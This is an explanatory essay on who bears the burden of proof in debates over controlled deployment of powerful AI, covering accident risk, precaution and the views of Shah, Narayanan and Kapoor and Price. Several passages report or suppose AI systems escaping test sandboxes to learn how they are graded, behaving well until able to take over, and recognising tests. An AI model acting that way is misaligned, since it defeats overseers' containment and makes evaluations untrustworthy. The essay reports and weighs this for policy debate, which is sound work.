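# Whether possible accidents are a reason to doubt the controlled deployment of powerful AI, and who bears the burden of proof

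## The argument about accidents, and what a burden of proof is

Companies and governments are using artificial intelligence (AI) in more and more settings, and several leading developers say they aim to build systems more capable than people at most intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect that people will keep such powerful AI under control and that it will do little catastrophic harm. Others think a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, is probable enough to justify slowing or halting the work. Much of the disagreement concerns accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended. It also involves a burden of proof, which is the rule that decides which side loses if neither makes its case.

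In the simplest form of the argument about accidents, someone forecasts that developers will test and supervise powerful AI and that things will mostly go well. A critic answers that accidents happen. The forecaster replies that they happen with every technology, including aeroplanes and medicines, so the critic's point proves nothing about AI. The conversation tends to stall here because both are right that accidents happen.

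An exchange of this kind took place in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion page on the forum LessWrong. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.) One writer found it odd that people worried about AI so often compare it with nuclear weapons. States build those weapons to threaten one another, but the writer had in mind AI systems that go wrong against everybody's wishes. The writer thought Chernobyl was a better comparison than the arms race, and asked why everyone can't agree that they don't want AI accidents, as they can about nuclear accidents.

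A commenter answered that heavy regulation of reactors is mostly about accidents. Everybody wants to avoid them, the commenter said, but people disagree about how much to give up to prevent every one, and serious accidents have happened anyway. The first writer agreed but did not see what point this made. Another commenter imagined two teams that would each rather risk a misaligned AI than lose the race to the other. The first writer thought this still sounded like Chernobyl, as if two countries had risked a meltdown to get cheap electricity first, and that it was surely better to let the other team win than to build the system that kills everyone. Somebody else brought up the wartime calculation of whether a bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. None of this settled the matter, and the disagreement about how much to give up comes closest to explaining why. A reactor's owner and its neighbours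 all want to avoid a meltdown, but they can still argue for decades over the cost of the containment building.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, took the first writer's side of the question that same month. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview of 6 August 2019, he mentioned his recent forum comment on the nuclear analogy. He said that mutually assured destruction requires each side to be able to hurt the other, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt whoever caused it, so he expected developers to be careful. He estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who, like him, worry about the long-term future. He called the number extremely rough. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in smaller ways first and researchers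 would learn from the failures. More recently, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned the common assumption that people cannot coordinate to limit the risk from AI, and asked what makes it difficult.

### Accident, misuse and negligence

An accident here means harm that nobody intended, even if someone was careless. Misuse is intended harm, as when a criminal uses an AI system to break into a bank. Because the distinction depends on what people intended, harm done by a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not want, counts as an accident. Usage varies. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, listed misalignment as a separate category, for outcomes that the AI aimed for but its creators did not want, and kept "accident" for plain error. She also doubted that the categories help much with particular scenarios.

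In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) objected that the word "accident" lets developers off too lightly. (An "x-risk", or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or a comparable loss.) He argued that the word suggests an unforeseeable event, when it is more likely that people under competitive pressure would fail to take an obvious risk seriously. Good intentions would not excuse them. Several readers replied that calling something an accident doesn't imply that nobody is to blame. Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, noted that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title but still assigned blame in its report. Olivier Coutu supported Krueger's objection, observing that road-safety specialists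 have been giving up the term for much the same reason.

Krueger later added that he objected to the two-way division more than to the word. He thinks most of the extinction risk from AI is structural, like climate change. It comes from incentives that push many actors towards less caution, rather than from a malicious actor or any one mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that some dangers, such as AI's effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence, fit neither category.

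The dispute over vocabulary matters to the main argument because a forecast that AI will stay under control is partly a forecast about the people controlling it. A critic who says "accidents happen" may mean only that machines sometimes break, which the forecaster can fairly call a truism. But if the critic means that companies in a race will skip precautions they know they need, that is a definite claim about AI developers, and evidence can count for or against it.

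### What the forecast assumes

Controlled deployment means releasing an AI system with testing, monitoring, limits on access and the ability to withdraw it. For example, a developer might test a system in-house, then release it to a few customers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect something like this to happen. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they argued that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

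On accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor gave almost the same reply as the forecaster. They said responsibility should rest mainly with developers and deployers, "just like other technologies", with regulation where market pressure falls short. Like the writer in the 2019 thread, they thought AI, except military AI, should be compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. But they listed ways their optimism could prove wrong. Competition might be fiercer than usual, or a single company might grow so large that a mistake could ruin both the company and much of society. An AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, might also escape from a small-scale user and copy itself. They treated this last case as misalignment, which they discussed separately from accidents, so their reassurance about ordinary accidents was not meant to cover it.

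Controlled deployment depends on a system's dangerous faults showing up while the stakes are low. Commenters in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* disagreed about whether they would. One expected smaller failures with the same underlying cause to come before any extinction-level failure, so people would notice, understand and fix the problem. That commenter anticipated the objection that developers would treat the symptoms and not the cause. Another commenter thought very capable systems would have new kinds of problems that weaker systems would never show.

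Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks), is still hopeful but acknowledges the difficulty. In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shah said that AI systems will at some point go from too weak to take over to strong enough, and that a system that knew where that point was could behave well until it had passed it. Safety methods have to keep working through that transition. He thinks they probably will, because researchers can study many of the underlying problems beforehand and because he has found no compelling argument that catastrophe happens by default.

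Six months later, on the same podcast, Tom Reed interviewed a researcher whose new nonprofit, Resolution, backs neglected lines of safety research. The researcher thought the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) could work, but was alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

These two positions are compatible, because there may be no strong argument either that control will fail or that it will succeed. Shah takes some comfort from the lack of a strong argument for failure, while Reed's guest is alarmed that there is none for success. When neither case is complete, the conclusion depends largely on who bears the burden of proof.

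### Three uses of "burden of proof"

In conversation, whoever makes a claim bears the burden of proof and should be ready to defend it. The forecaster has claimed that powerful AI will stay under control, and so should explain how. A critic who only asks for that explanation has nothing to defend yet, but one who adds that an accident will probably be catastrophic has also made a claim and should defend it. If neither can defend their claim, both can suspend judgement.

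A court cannot do that, because it has to reach a verdict. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced or too thin. In an English or American criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so a jury that remains unsure must acquit. An acquittal does not mean the jury found the defendant innocent. Lawyers put the burden on the prosecution partly because they think punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go, a judgement that cannot be drawn from the evidence in a given trial.

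In regulation, the burden of proof determines what the law forbids or allows while the evidence is still missing. A company generally may not sell a new medicine until it has shown a regulator that the drug is safe and works. The same company can usually sell a new kind of chair without asking anyone, and authorities who want the chair off the market must show that it is dangerous. Delay hurts whoever bears the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed this difference between governments on AI, with the European Union leaning towards precaution and the United States preferring to wait for known harms or market failures. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay mainly about misuse, they wrote that precaution is sometimes warranted, but that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting an activity because of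 anticipated harm than for responding to harm already demonstrated.

People arguing about AI easily confuse these uses of "burden of proof." It is fair to say "You have not shown that it is dangerous" in conversation, but that doesn't show that the system is safe. Whether the law should allow the system depends on where the law has put the burden, and somebody has to defend that choice. Critics can make the same mistake by treating a missing proof of safety as evidence of danger.

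The burden of proof also differs from the standard of proof, which is how strong the case must be to meet the burden. A claimant in a civil suit and a prosecutor in a criminal trial both carry the burden, but the claimant usually needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Likewise, a rule that AI developers must show their systems are safe could require them to pass a short list of tests or to provide something close to a mathematical proof. With a stricter standard, a society will permit fewer dangerous systems (missed dangers) but hold back more safe ones (false alarms).

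### What to believe and what to permit

Two terms from probability help in judging what an accident shows. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, such as the probability, before any crash, that a new type of airliner has a dangerous design fault. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in similar cases, such as the share of earlier types that turned out to have such a fault. People often take their prior from a base rate, which is harder with AI because they disagree about which cases are similar.

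The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A burst tyre is about as probable on a sound aircraft as on a badly designed one, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about the design. The forecaster who says accidents happen with every technology is in effect making this point about AI accidents. The same reasoning applies to evidence of safety. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the good behaviour of today's models does little to reassure him, since they do not yet have the abilities that made him worry.

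Further study is more likely to settle some probabilities than others. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that more observation is unlikely to do the same for an analyst's estimate of a 10 percent chance of nuclear war within a decade. They compared catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and researchers may be able to establish whether it is. Someone who accepts this comparison has a reason to value research highly, but still has to decide what developers may do before the results come in.

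That decision is a separate question from how large the risk is, but the dispute about accidents often confuses the two. One commenter in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* distinguished them. The commenter wrote that many people seemed to believe nobody should build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it would be beneficial. This could mean that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof. It could also mean that going ahead without one would be irresponsible, given how bad extinction is, even if catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The commenter rejected the first claim and was unsure about the second, since powerful AI might also reduce other risks to humanity. A reply suggested that the real disagreement was over how bad a single failure of a sufficiently advanced AI would be.

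For Shah, how likely a harm is does not settle what to do about it. He does not expect catastrophic misalignment, but he finds it plausible enough to spend his career trying to prevent it. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI systems then in use were unfair in ways researchers had documented, but that society was right to keep using them while researchers worked on the problem, because the benefits were greater. It is much less clear whether the same reasoning could extend to a harm that nobody would survive to correct.

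People hold three main views about what to permit in the meantime. The first is that AI should go into use in the ordinary way until critics produce good evidence of serious harm. The second is that a system that could cause a catastrophe should stay out of use until its builders show that it is safe. The third is that neither side should bear the burden of proof, and that a system should be permitted when its possible benefits outweigh its possible harms, with each weighted by its probability.

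## The view that critics must show a danger first

The plainest statement of this view comes from Max More, a philosopher and early leader of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limits through technology. In the mid-2000s he proposed a "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require restriction before anyone has proved harm. He thought the freedom to invent was so valuable that people should keep it unless someone could justify taking it away. "The burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures," he wrote. In his view, they should also count the drawbacks of a restriction, including the inventions that people would have to do without.

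A participant in an online forum about AI risk objected that no experiment or deduction could prove or disprove More's rule, and that transhumanists would naturally write a rule that suited their values. The same holds for the precautionary principle. Those who place the burden of proof on AI's critics usually argue that any technology might have accidents, that delay leads to deaths, that AI could prevent disasters as well as cause them, and that a claim as unusual as human extinction needs unusually good evidence.

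### Any technology might have accidents

The mere possibility of an accident is not enough reason to stop a technology, since it would also have ruled out lifts, bridges and vaccines. Accidents are possible with any technology, so that possibility alone cannot be used to decide which ones to restrict.

Rohin Shah made a related point in early 2020, in an online discussion of the newsletter he then wrote about alignment research. A reader feared that AI might leap to human level with little warning. The reader imagined a laboratory spending a billion dollars on a single automated search through possible neural network designs and finding one far better than any before it. Shah asked why a laboratory would go from a million-dollar search to a billion-dollar one without trying ten million first, and why larger searches, which had so far brought only small gains, would suddenly bring an enormous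 one. The reader agreed that smaller searches would probably come first, but answered that a search can succeed by luck. The reader added that anyone extrapolating from the years before 2011 would have failed to predict the boom in deep learning that followed.

Shah replied that none of this gave him a reason to think the scenario likely. He wrote that nobody can rule out that we live in a simulation whose operators will switch it off unless we build them a tower to the moon. But he had limited time and wanted to spend it on dangers that somebody had given him a reason to expect.

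This is a good answer to someone who has only a possibility to offer. But it does not go as far as More's rule, because Shah was explaining which dangers deserve study, not what the law should permit, and he asked for much less than proof. Two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying set a similar standard in *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) They want people to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind these estimates, and they expect most new risks to turn out much like old ones.

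A critic of AI can show a danger by describing how an accident could happen. For example, a system might learn to pass its tests without learning to do what its makers want. The makers, who are racing a competitor, trust the test results and give the system more and more to run. Each step in this account could be wrong, but researchers can investigate each one. Replying that every technology has accidents doesn't answer the argument, because a technology such as a lift doesn't learn to pass its inspections. The critic has also given a reason to think the accident could be larger than a lift accident, which at worst kills the people in the lift.

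### Delay costs lives

The forum exchange about More's rule also contains an unusually blunt case against waiting. One participant, who managed a team writing safety-critical software, believed that technology had done far more good than harm and that speeding it up was the noblest thing a person could do. The manager asked others to suppose that human-level AI would conquer disease and natural death. Each day of delay would then cause all of that day's deaths, which the manager put at hundreds of thousands. In the manager's view, people capable of building AI who studied its risks instead would be to blame for those deaths.

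The daily figure is too high, since fewer than 200,000 people die each day from all causes, but the assumption matters more. The manager called it a bit naive, and it is at least as speculative as the catastrophe it is weighed against. The other participant replied that spending on AI safety was tiny compared with spending on AI development, so safety research could hardly be slowing it much. They also recommended *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delay is very harmful but that extinction would permanently prevent everything that delay only postpones. This did not persuade the manager, because the argument depends on valuing people who might live in the future, which the manager did not do.

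Extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive, so the risk matters even to someone who cares only about them. If AI would end death, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, but lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save more lives in expectation, about 80 million.

The case against delay is stronger for a system with measured benefits, such as a program that finds tumours radiologists miss, than for one that nobody has built. The benefits of an unbuilt system are as uncertain as its dangers, yet under More's rule, only critics have to prove their forecast.

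### "Show me the code"

The software manager's second demand was for a working demonstration. Critics would have to build a general problem-solver from the designs researchers were then using and put it in a simplified, simulated world containing honeypots, which are traps that look like means of escape. They could then watch whether the system tried to hack its way out and preserve itself at all costs, or simply asked its makers what they had meant. They would also have to give a technical reason to expect the same behaviour in larger and more complex settings. The manager thought the system would behave well, but promised to stay open to the opposite result if others could repeat the experiment.

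The other participant gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that had spread filth through a house. The manager answered that this was nothing like general intelligence and that the owner had easily caught it and switched it off. The manager also rejected theoretical results about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, because real designs might fail in different ways. The manager said that all software has bugs and engineers know how to deal with them, so critics needed to show software that had worked against its makers and succeeded.

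The manager deserves credit for naming in advance what would count as evidence. Something close to it has since happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how their test was graded. The manager had considered this sort of break-out unlikely unless the critics were right, and so should now think the critics more likely to be right.

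How much more is a separate question. The models were pursuing a test score, not trying to preserve themselves or harm people, so the manager's request for a reason to expect worse at larger scale would still need an answer. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a software developer took roughly this position. The incident had broken assumptions the columnist once considered basic, such as that a program in an isolated test environment stays there. The columnist still found many doom scenarios unpersuasive, but did not think that excused ignoring what had happened. Someone who dismisses the incident as mere carelessness may also have a point, but should then say what result would count as a demonstration, because otherwise the demand for one can never be met.

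A successful test is also less reassuring than the manager supposed. One participant in the 2020 discussion wrote that trying hundreds of designs in a laboratory is fine as long as no design can break out or recognise the test and behave well until release. Nobody can demonstrate a full-scale catastrophe to prove that it was possible, so critics can only show smaller failures and argue from them.

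Shah expected in 2020 that if the long-term worries were sound, evidence would build up and people would take it seriously, as they would if they learned that any system above a certain size would kill everyone. The other participant thought that people who ignored the existing evidence would ignore later evidence too, and compared them to creationists shown one more fossil. Shah answered that the evidence at the time was too poor to show how people would treat better evidence. The other participant also worried that, even with better evidence, a few people who failed to understand the danger could still build the system.

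### AI might prevent disasters

In July 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published a computing veteran's response to Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The writer suggested replacing "destroy" with "save" in the claim that AI will destroy humanity, and thought the new claim was much more plausible. Somebody could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use the same AI to develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps one that works against all such viruses. AI might also help people deal with an asteroid, runaway climate change or the collapse of supply chains, and a ban could prevent such benefits along with the harm.

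The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied what he calls arguments from mere possibility, in which someone objects to a technology because it might lead to some disaster, without giving any reason to expect it. He recommends asking whether the technology might just as well have the opposite effect, and whether the same disaster might happen without it. If so, the mere possibility of disaster is no reason to accept or reject the technology.

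But when possibilities cancel out, both sides lose an argument. AI ending disease is also a possibility, so someone who uses Hansson's test against a critic's fears can't then cite the hoped-for cures as a reason not to delay. The *Persuasion* writer avoids this difficulty by claiming that rescue is more probable than ruin, but supports this forecast mainly by listing dangers that AI might reduce. The list doesn't show how much AI would reduce any of them, or how probable the dangers from AI itself are.

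Delaying a safe system is also easier to recover from than releasing a dangerous one. If people delay a useful system for five years and then find it was safe, they lose five years of its benefits, which may be a great deal, but nobody can correct the release of a system that kills everyone. This difference matters less for the asteroid, since a large one could kill everyone while people waited for the AI that might have deflected it. But large strikes are extremely rare, and a short delay would add little to that risk.

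Miotti's proposal was also narrower than the reply to it, since it would ban only superintelligence. A system that designs vaccines might not need to outdo people at everything, so whether the ban would prevent the vaccine depends on whether less general systems could design it. The *Persuasion* writer still called AI dangerous in some respects and wanted experts independent of the companies to test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

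### Extraordinary claims and ordinary ones

Sceptics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire, applies this maxim to AI. It objects that once human extinction enters a risk calculation, almost any sacrifice to avoid it begins to look tolerable. The severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and people should estimate the two separately.

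The article's main historical example is the wartime question of whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other physicists calculated whether the reaction would release energy faster than the air could lose it, and found that it would not. The Trinity test took place three years after the question first came up. The writer admired the physicists for investigating a frightening hypothesis before deciding. But the example fits the writer's maxim badly, because the people building the bomb took it upon themselves to show that the air wouldn't burn, and nobody asked those who were worried for extraordinary evidence that it would.

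The writer was disputing a claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, was also doubtful. He called it absurd to suppose that the whole internet was vulnerable, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Taiwanese summary of a Guardian article. British government testers had recently found that Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, could break into only small and weakly defended systems on its own.

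Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the warnings of extinction are sincere but mistaken, were less dismissive of the botnet. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they called Amodei's wording somewhat hyperbolic but said the idea was "not obviously outside the realm of possibility" and deserved study. Narayanan saw the claim as a new version of a familiar danger. Five years earlier, before AI was part of the concern, he had taught undergraduates that a cascade of failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for a long time.

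What counts as extraordinary therefore depends on one's prior. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a test result is a hundred times as probable if a system is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who began with a 1 in 10,000 chance of danger should now put it at about 1 percent, while someone who began with 1 in 10 should put it at about 92 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but only the first still has grounds to call the danger far-fetched.

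The prior depends in turn on which past cases a person thinks are similar. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress in AI, recalled the first weeks of COVID-19 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen had described two camps. One extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other, the "base-raters", noted that the world seldom changes quickly and doubted that the worst would happen, even if they couldn't say why. Their reasoning is usually sound, but it failed badly in this case.

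The group anticipated the complaint that it had picked a fear that came true rather than one that did not, such as the panic about Halley's Comet in 1910. It replied that it was only asking people to use their best judgement and not to treat great uncertainty as certain safety. Still, worry about a pandemic was easier to justify in March 2020 than worry about AI is. The previous century had included several pandemics, so another was hardly extraordinary, but people have no such record of encounters with machines more capable than themselves.

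Some sceptics say nobody can put a number on the risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told the Guardian that percentage estimates of the risk of human extinction are unscientific because they can be neither confirmed nor refuted, 聯合新聞網 reported. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, a September 2026 Big Technology newsletter, also calls the estimates guesswork, but considers it unwise to dismiss the fears behind them. If the probability is unknown, sceptics have no more basis for calling it tiny than Amodei's colleagues have for putting it above 10 percent.

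Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar problem in their own position. In a September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they considered the charge that treating AI as a normal technology is almost a tautology. They answered that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. Someone who finds it extraordinary that people could keep control of machines far more capable than themselves can also quote the maxim and ask for extraordinary evidence that people will keep control.

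### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most developed case for putting the burden of proof on AI's critics, largely because it explains what would contain the accidents. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI will take decades to change the world, and that people and institutions will have time to correct their mistakes. They don't mean that AI will matter little, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

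They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They found that most of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal risk, still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool shows the value of caution. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

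Ordinary engineering would limit the damage from such mistakes. Designers can make a system fall back to a safe state when it fails, give it access only to what it needs, and have it stop automatically when some measure passes a limit. Stock exchanges adopted new automatic halts of this kind after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Where competition tempts companies to cut corners, as it once did steamboat owners and meatpackers, regulation can penalise carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo, which was careful, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admitted that social media had gone worse, because harm is hard to trace to a company's recommendation algorithm and regulators were slow to act.

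They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because they hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because its supporters had not justified it to anyone who didn't already share the supporters' premises. But reasonable people can also reject the belief that powerful AI will stay under control, and they will be exposed to the risk anyway, so the principle protects them less well than it protects developers.

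In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor used the same reasoning to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. Thompson largely accepted their account of its economic effects, as they reported in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but argued that even developers don't know what abilities will emerge, and that this could justify keeping products off the market. They replied with the history of encryption. In the 1990s the American government, fearing that encryption would help criminals, restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The episode is a good example of a false alarm, though the worst anyone feared from encryption was much less than what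 critics fear from AI.

The AI Futures Project disputes the expectation of slow adoption, arguing that the most aggressive users set the pace even if hospitals are cautious. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still chooses the treatment, so the figure does not show that doctors have handed their decisions over to AI. The group's better example is AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately, without waiting for outside approval. The group expects that research to produce far more capable systems.

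The main disagreement is over whether AI will greatly outperform people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, so they expect monitoring and security to suffice. The forecasters agree that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubt that it will stay there. They compare later systems to a foreign intelligence service. A good password keeps out ordinary criminals, but a spy agency must also make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy. If the forecasters are right about future abilities, the sepsis program is a poor guide to the accidents that matter most, because it was not trying to get past the people who checked it.

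Narayanan and Kapoor think research could show that the risk of misaligned AI is zero, but could not show this for nuclear war. The forecasters also reject this distinction. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus disagree widely about nuclear war too. A quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. New facts could change estimates of either risk, so the two risks seem to differ only in degree. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that research on AI might remove more of the uncertainty.

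In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan had said that the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. That view came under some strain in the summer of 2026, when the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. They responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They agreed with security specialists that OpenAI had taken inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they said that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that control will remain possible as agents improve only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies run themselves. They remained cautiously optimistic, but their optimism now depended on investments and policies that did not yet exist.

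*AI as Normal Technology* argues that governments should prepare for dangers without waiting for proof. It favours resilience, which means strengthening hospitals, power grids and other systems so that they can withstand harm from any source. This restricts nobody's freedom to build AI. The paper acknowledges that governments seldom prepare in this way. It cites a 2019 warning from an international panel that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and governments never carried out most of them, even though the panels had shown the danger with numbers and precedents.

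## The view that builders must show safety first

People who learn from the neglect of those pandemic warnings may doubt that it is safe to wait for critics to prove a danger, because the proof might come too late or change nothing. On the second view, the builders bear the burden of proof and must show that a system that could cause a catastrophe is safe enough before it is used.

### Unequal costs of error

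The case for this view starts from how bad a mistake could be. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of two Cambridge centres that study the risks and future of technology, proposed a rule about this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and he thinks this holds in fields from aviation to zoo-keeping. An airline can accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that the coffee machine will break during a flight, but not the same chance that a wing will.

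Price took part of his argument from Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science. In a 2007 essay, Douglas argued that scientists, like everyone else, should consider what will happen if they are mistaken. Two groups that make errors equally often may still have good reason to decide differently if their errors do different amounts of harm. Emergency-room doctors treat many patients who aren't having a heart attack as if they might be, because a missed heart attack can kill. A criminal court does the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concluded that unequal harm from errors justifies unequal burdens of proof.

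Courts presume innocence because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. When missing a danger from a new technology is worse than raising a false alarm, the same reasoning requires builders to show that the technology is safe, rather than presuming it safe until proven dangerous. Suppose a missed danger would do a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm. Restriction then does less harm on average than permission whenever the chance of danger is above roughly one in a thousand.

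Price suggested commercial aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that might threaten the whole species. He assumed about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. This limit is generous, because the same odds imply an average of 0.00002 deaths for a flight carrying 200 people but 800 deaths for a system that could kill eight billion.

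The comparison with an emergency room works best when false alarms do little harm. A patient with heartburn spends an evening having tests, but many people could die if a system that would have cured diseases is held back. Price's rule still applies, because extinction is far worse than delay, but the more harm a delay does, the more probable the danger must be to justify the delay.

Price was writing against a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI was already doing. He accused the journal of dismissing leading scientists without the expertise to do so. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence for the editorial's supporting claim that talk of extinction distracts people by encouraging investment in AI. They thought ChatGPT's success was a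 simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. But the editorial was partly about priorities, and someone can accept Price's rule and still think that bias and surveillance deserve most of the attention. Price answered that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk.

Price's rule also sets out when people may ignore a risk, but not what they should do about one they can't ignore. They might fund research, require a licence or impose a ban. And without some filter, the rule would cover every imaginable catastrophe, including Rohin Shah's simulators and their tower to the moon. Price's filter is expertise. He advised people to listen to experts, to be wary when those with something to lose attack the experts' motives, and not to scorn unwelcome advice the way NASA officials did when engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. He admitted that AI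 has major figures on both sides, but thought those who dismiss the danger need a much stronger case than those who warn of it.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another philosopher argued that sceptics must either be confident that the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that isn't, and that both positions are unreasonable. A sceptic might reply that, because resources are limited, some real risks are too small or too hard to reduce to be worth addressing, which is at least open to debate.

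### Houses, toys and dragons

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI development, a campaigner for a pause wanted to move the burden of proof to AI companies, which the campaigner called its rightful place, and cited a poll in which 82 percent of American adults favoured going slowly. One commenter asked why the burden belonged there. With nearly every earlier technology, the commenter wrote, inventors at first did much as they liked, and governments introduced controls after people had seen the harm, as with the pesticide DDT, the industrial chemicals known as PCBs, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even the American drug regulator began to require proof of safety only in 1938. The commenter also distrusted polls on such questions, because people in most countries surveyed were more likely to call genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite decades of reassuring research.

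These examples show that governments have usually waited, but they don't show that waiting worked. Asbestos is a standard argument for the other side. *Precautionary Principles*, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, uses it to explain why people wanted a precautionary principle: regulators disregarded the danger for lack of scientific proof, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

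A second commenter replied that the makers of AI systems are best able to test them, so letting them require others to prove the danger creates a bad incentive. The commenter said that Western countries had for about half a century required makers to ensure that houses, bridges, consumer electronics and children's toys were safe, and that most countries license their engineers. The first commenter answered that these rules rest on decades of experience and came only after people had been hurt. The second didn't accept this as a reason to wait, because engineers now try to identify hazards before they build, and courts can hold a maker responsible for a known danger even where no regulator exists. The second also asked whether decades of computers failing to do exactly what people wanted might count as experience.

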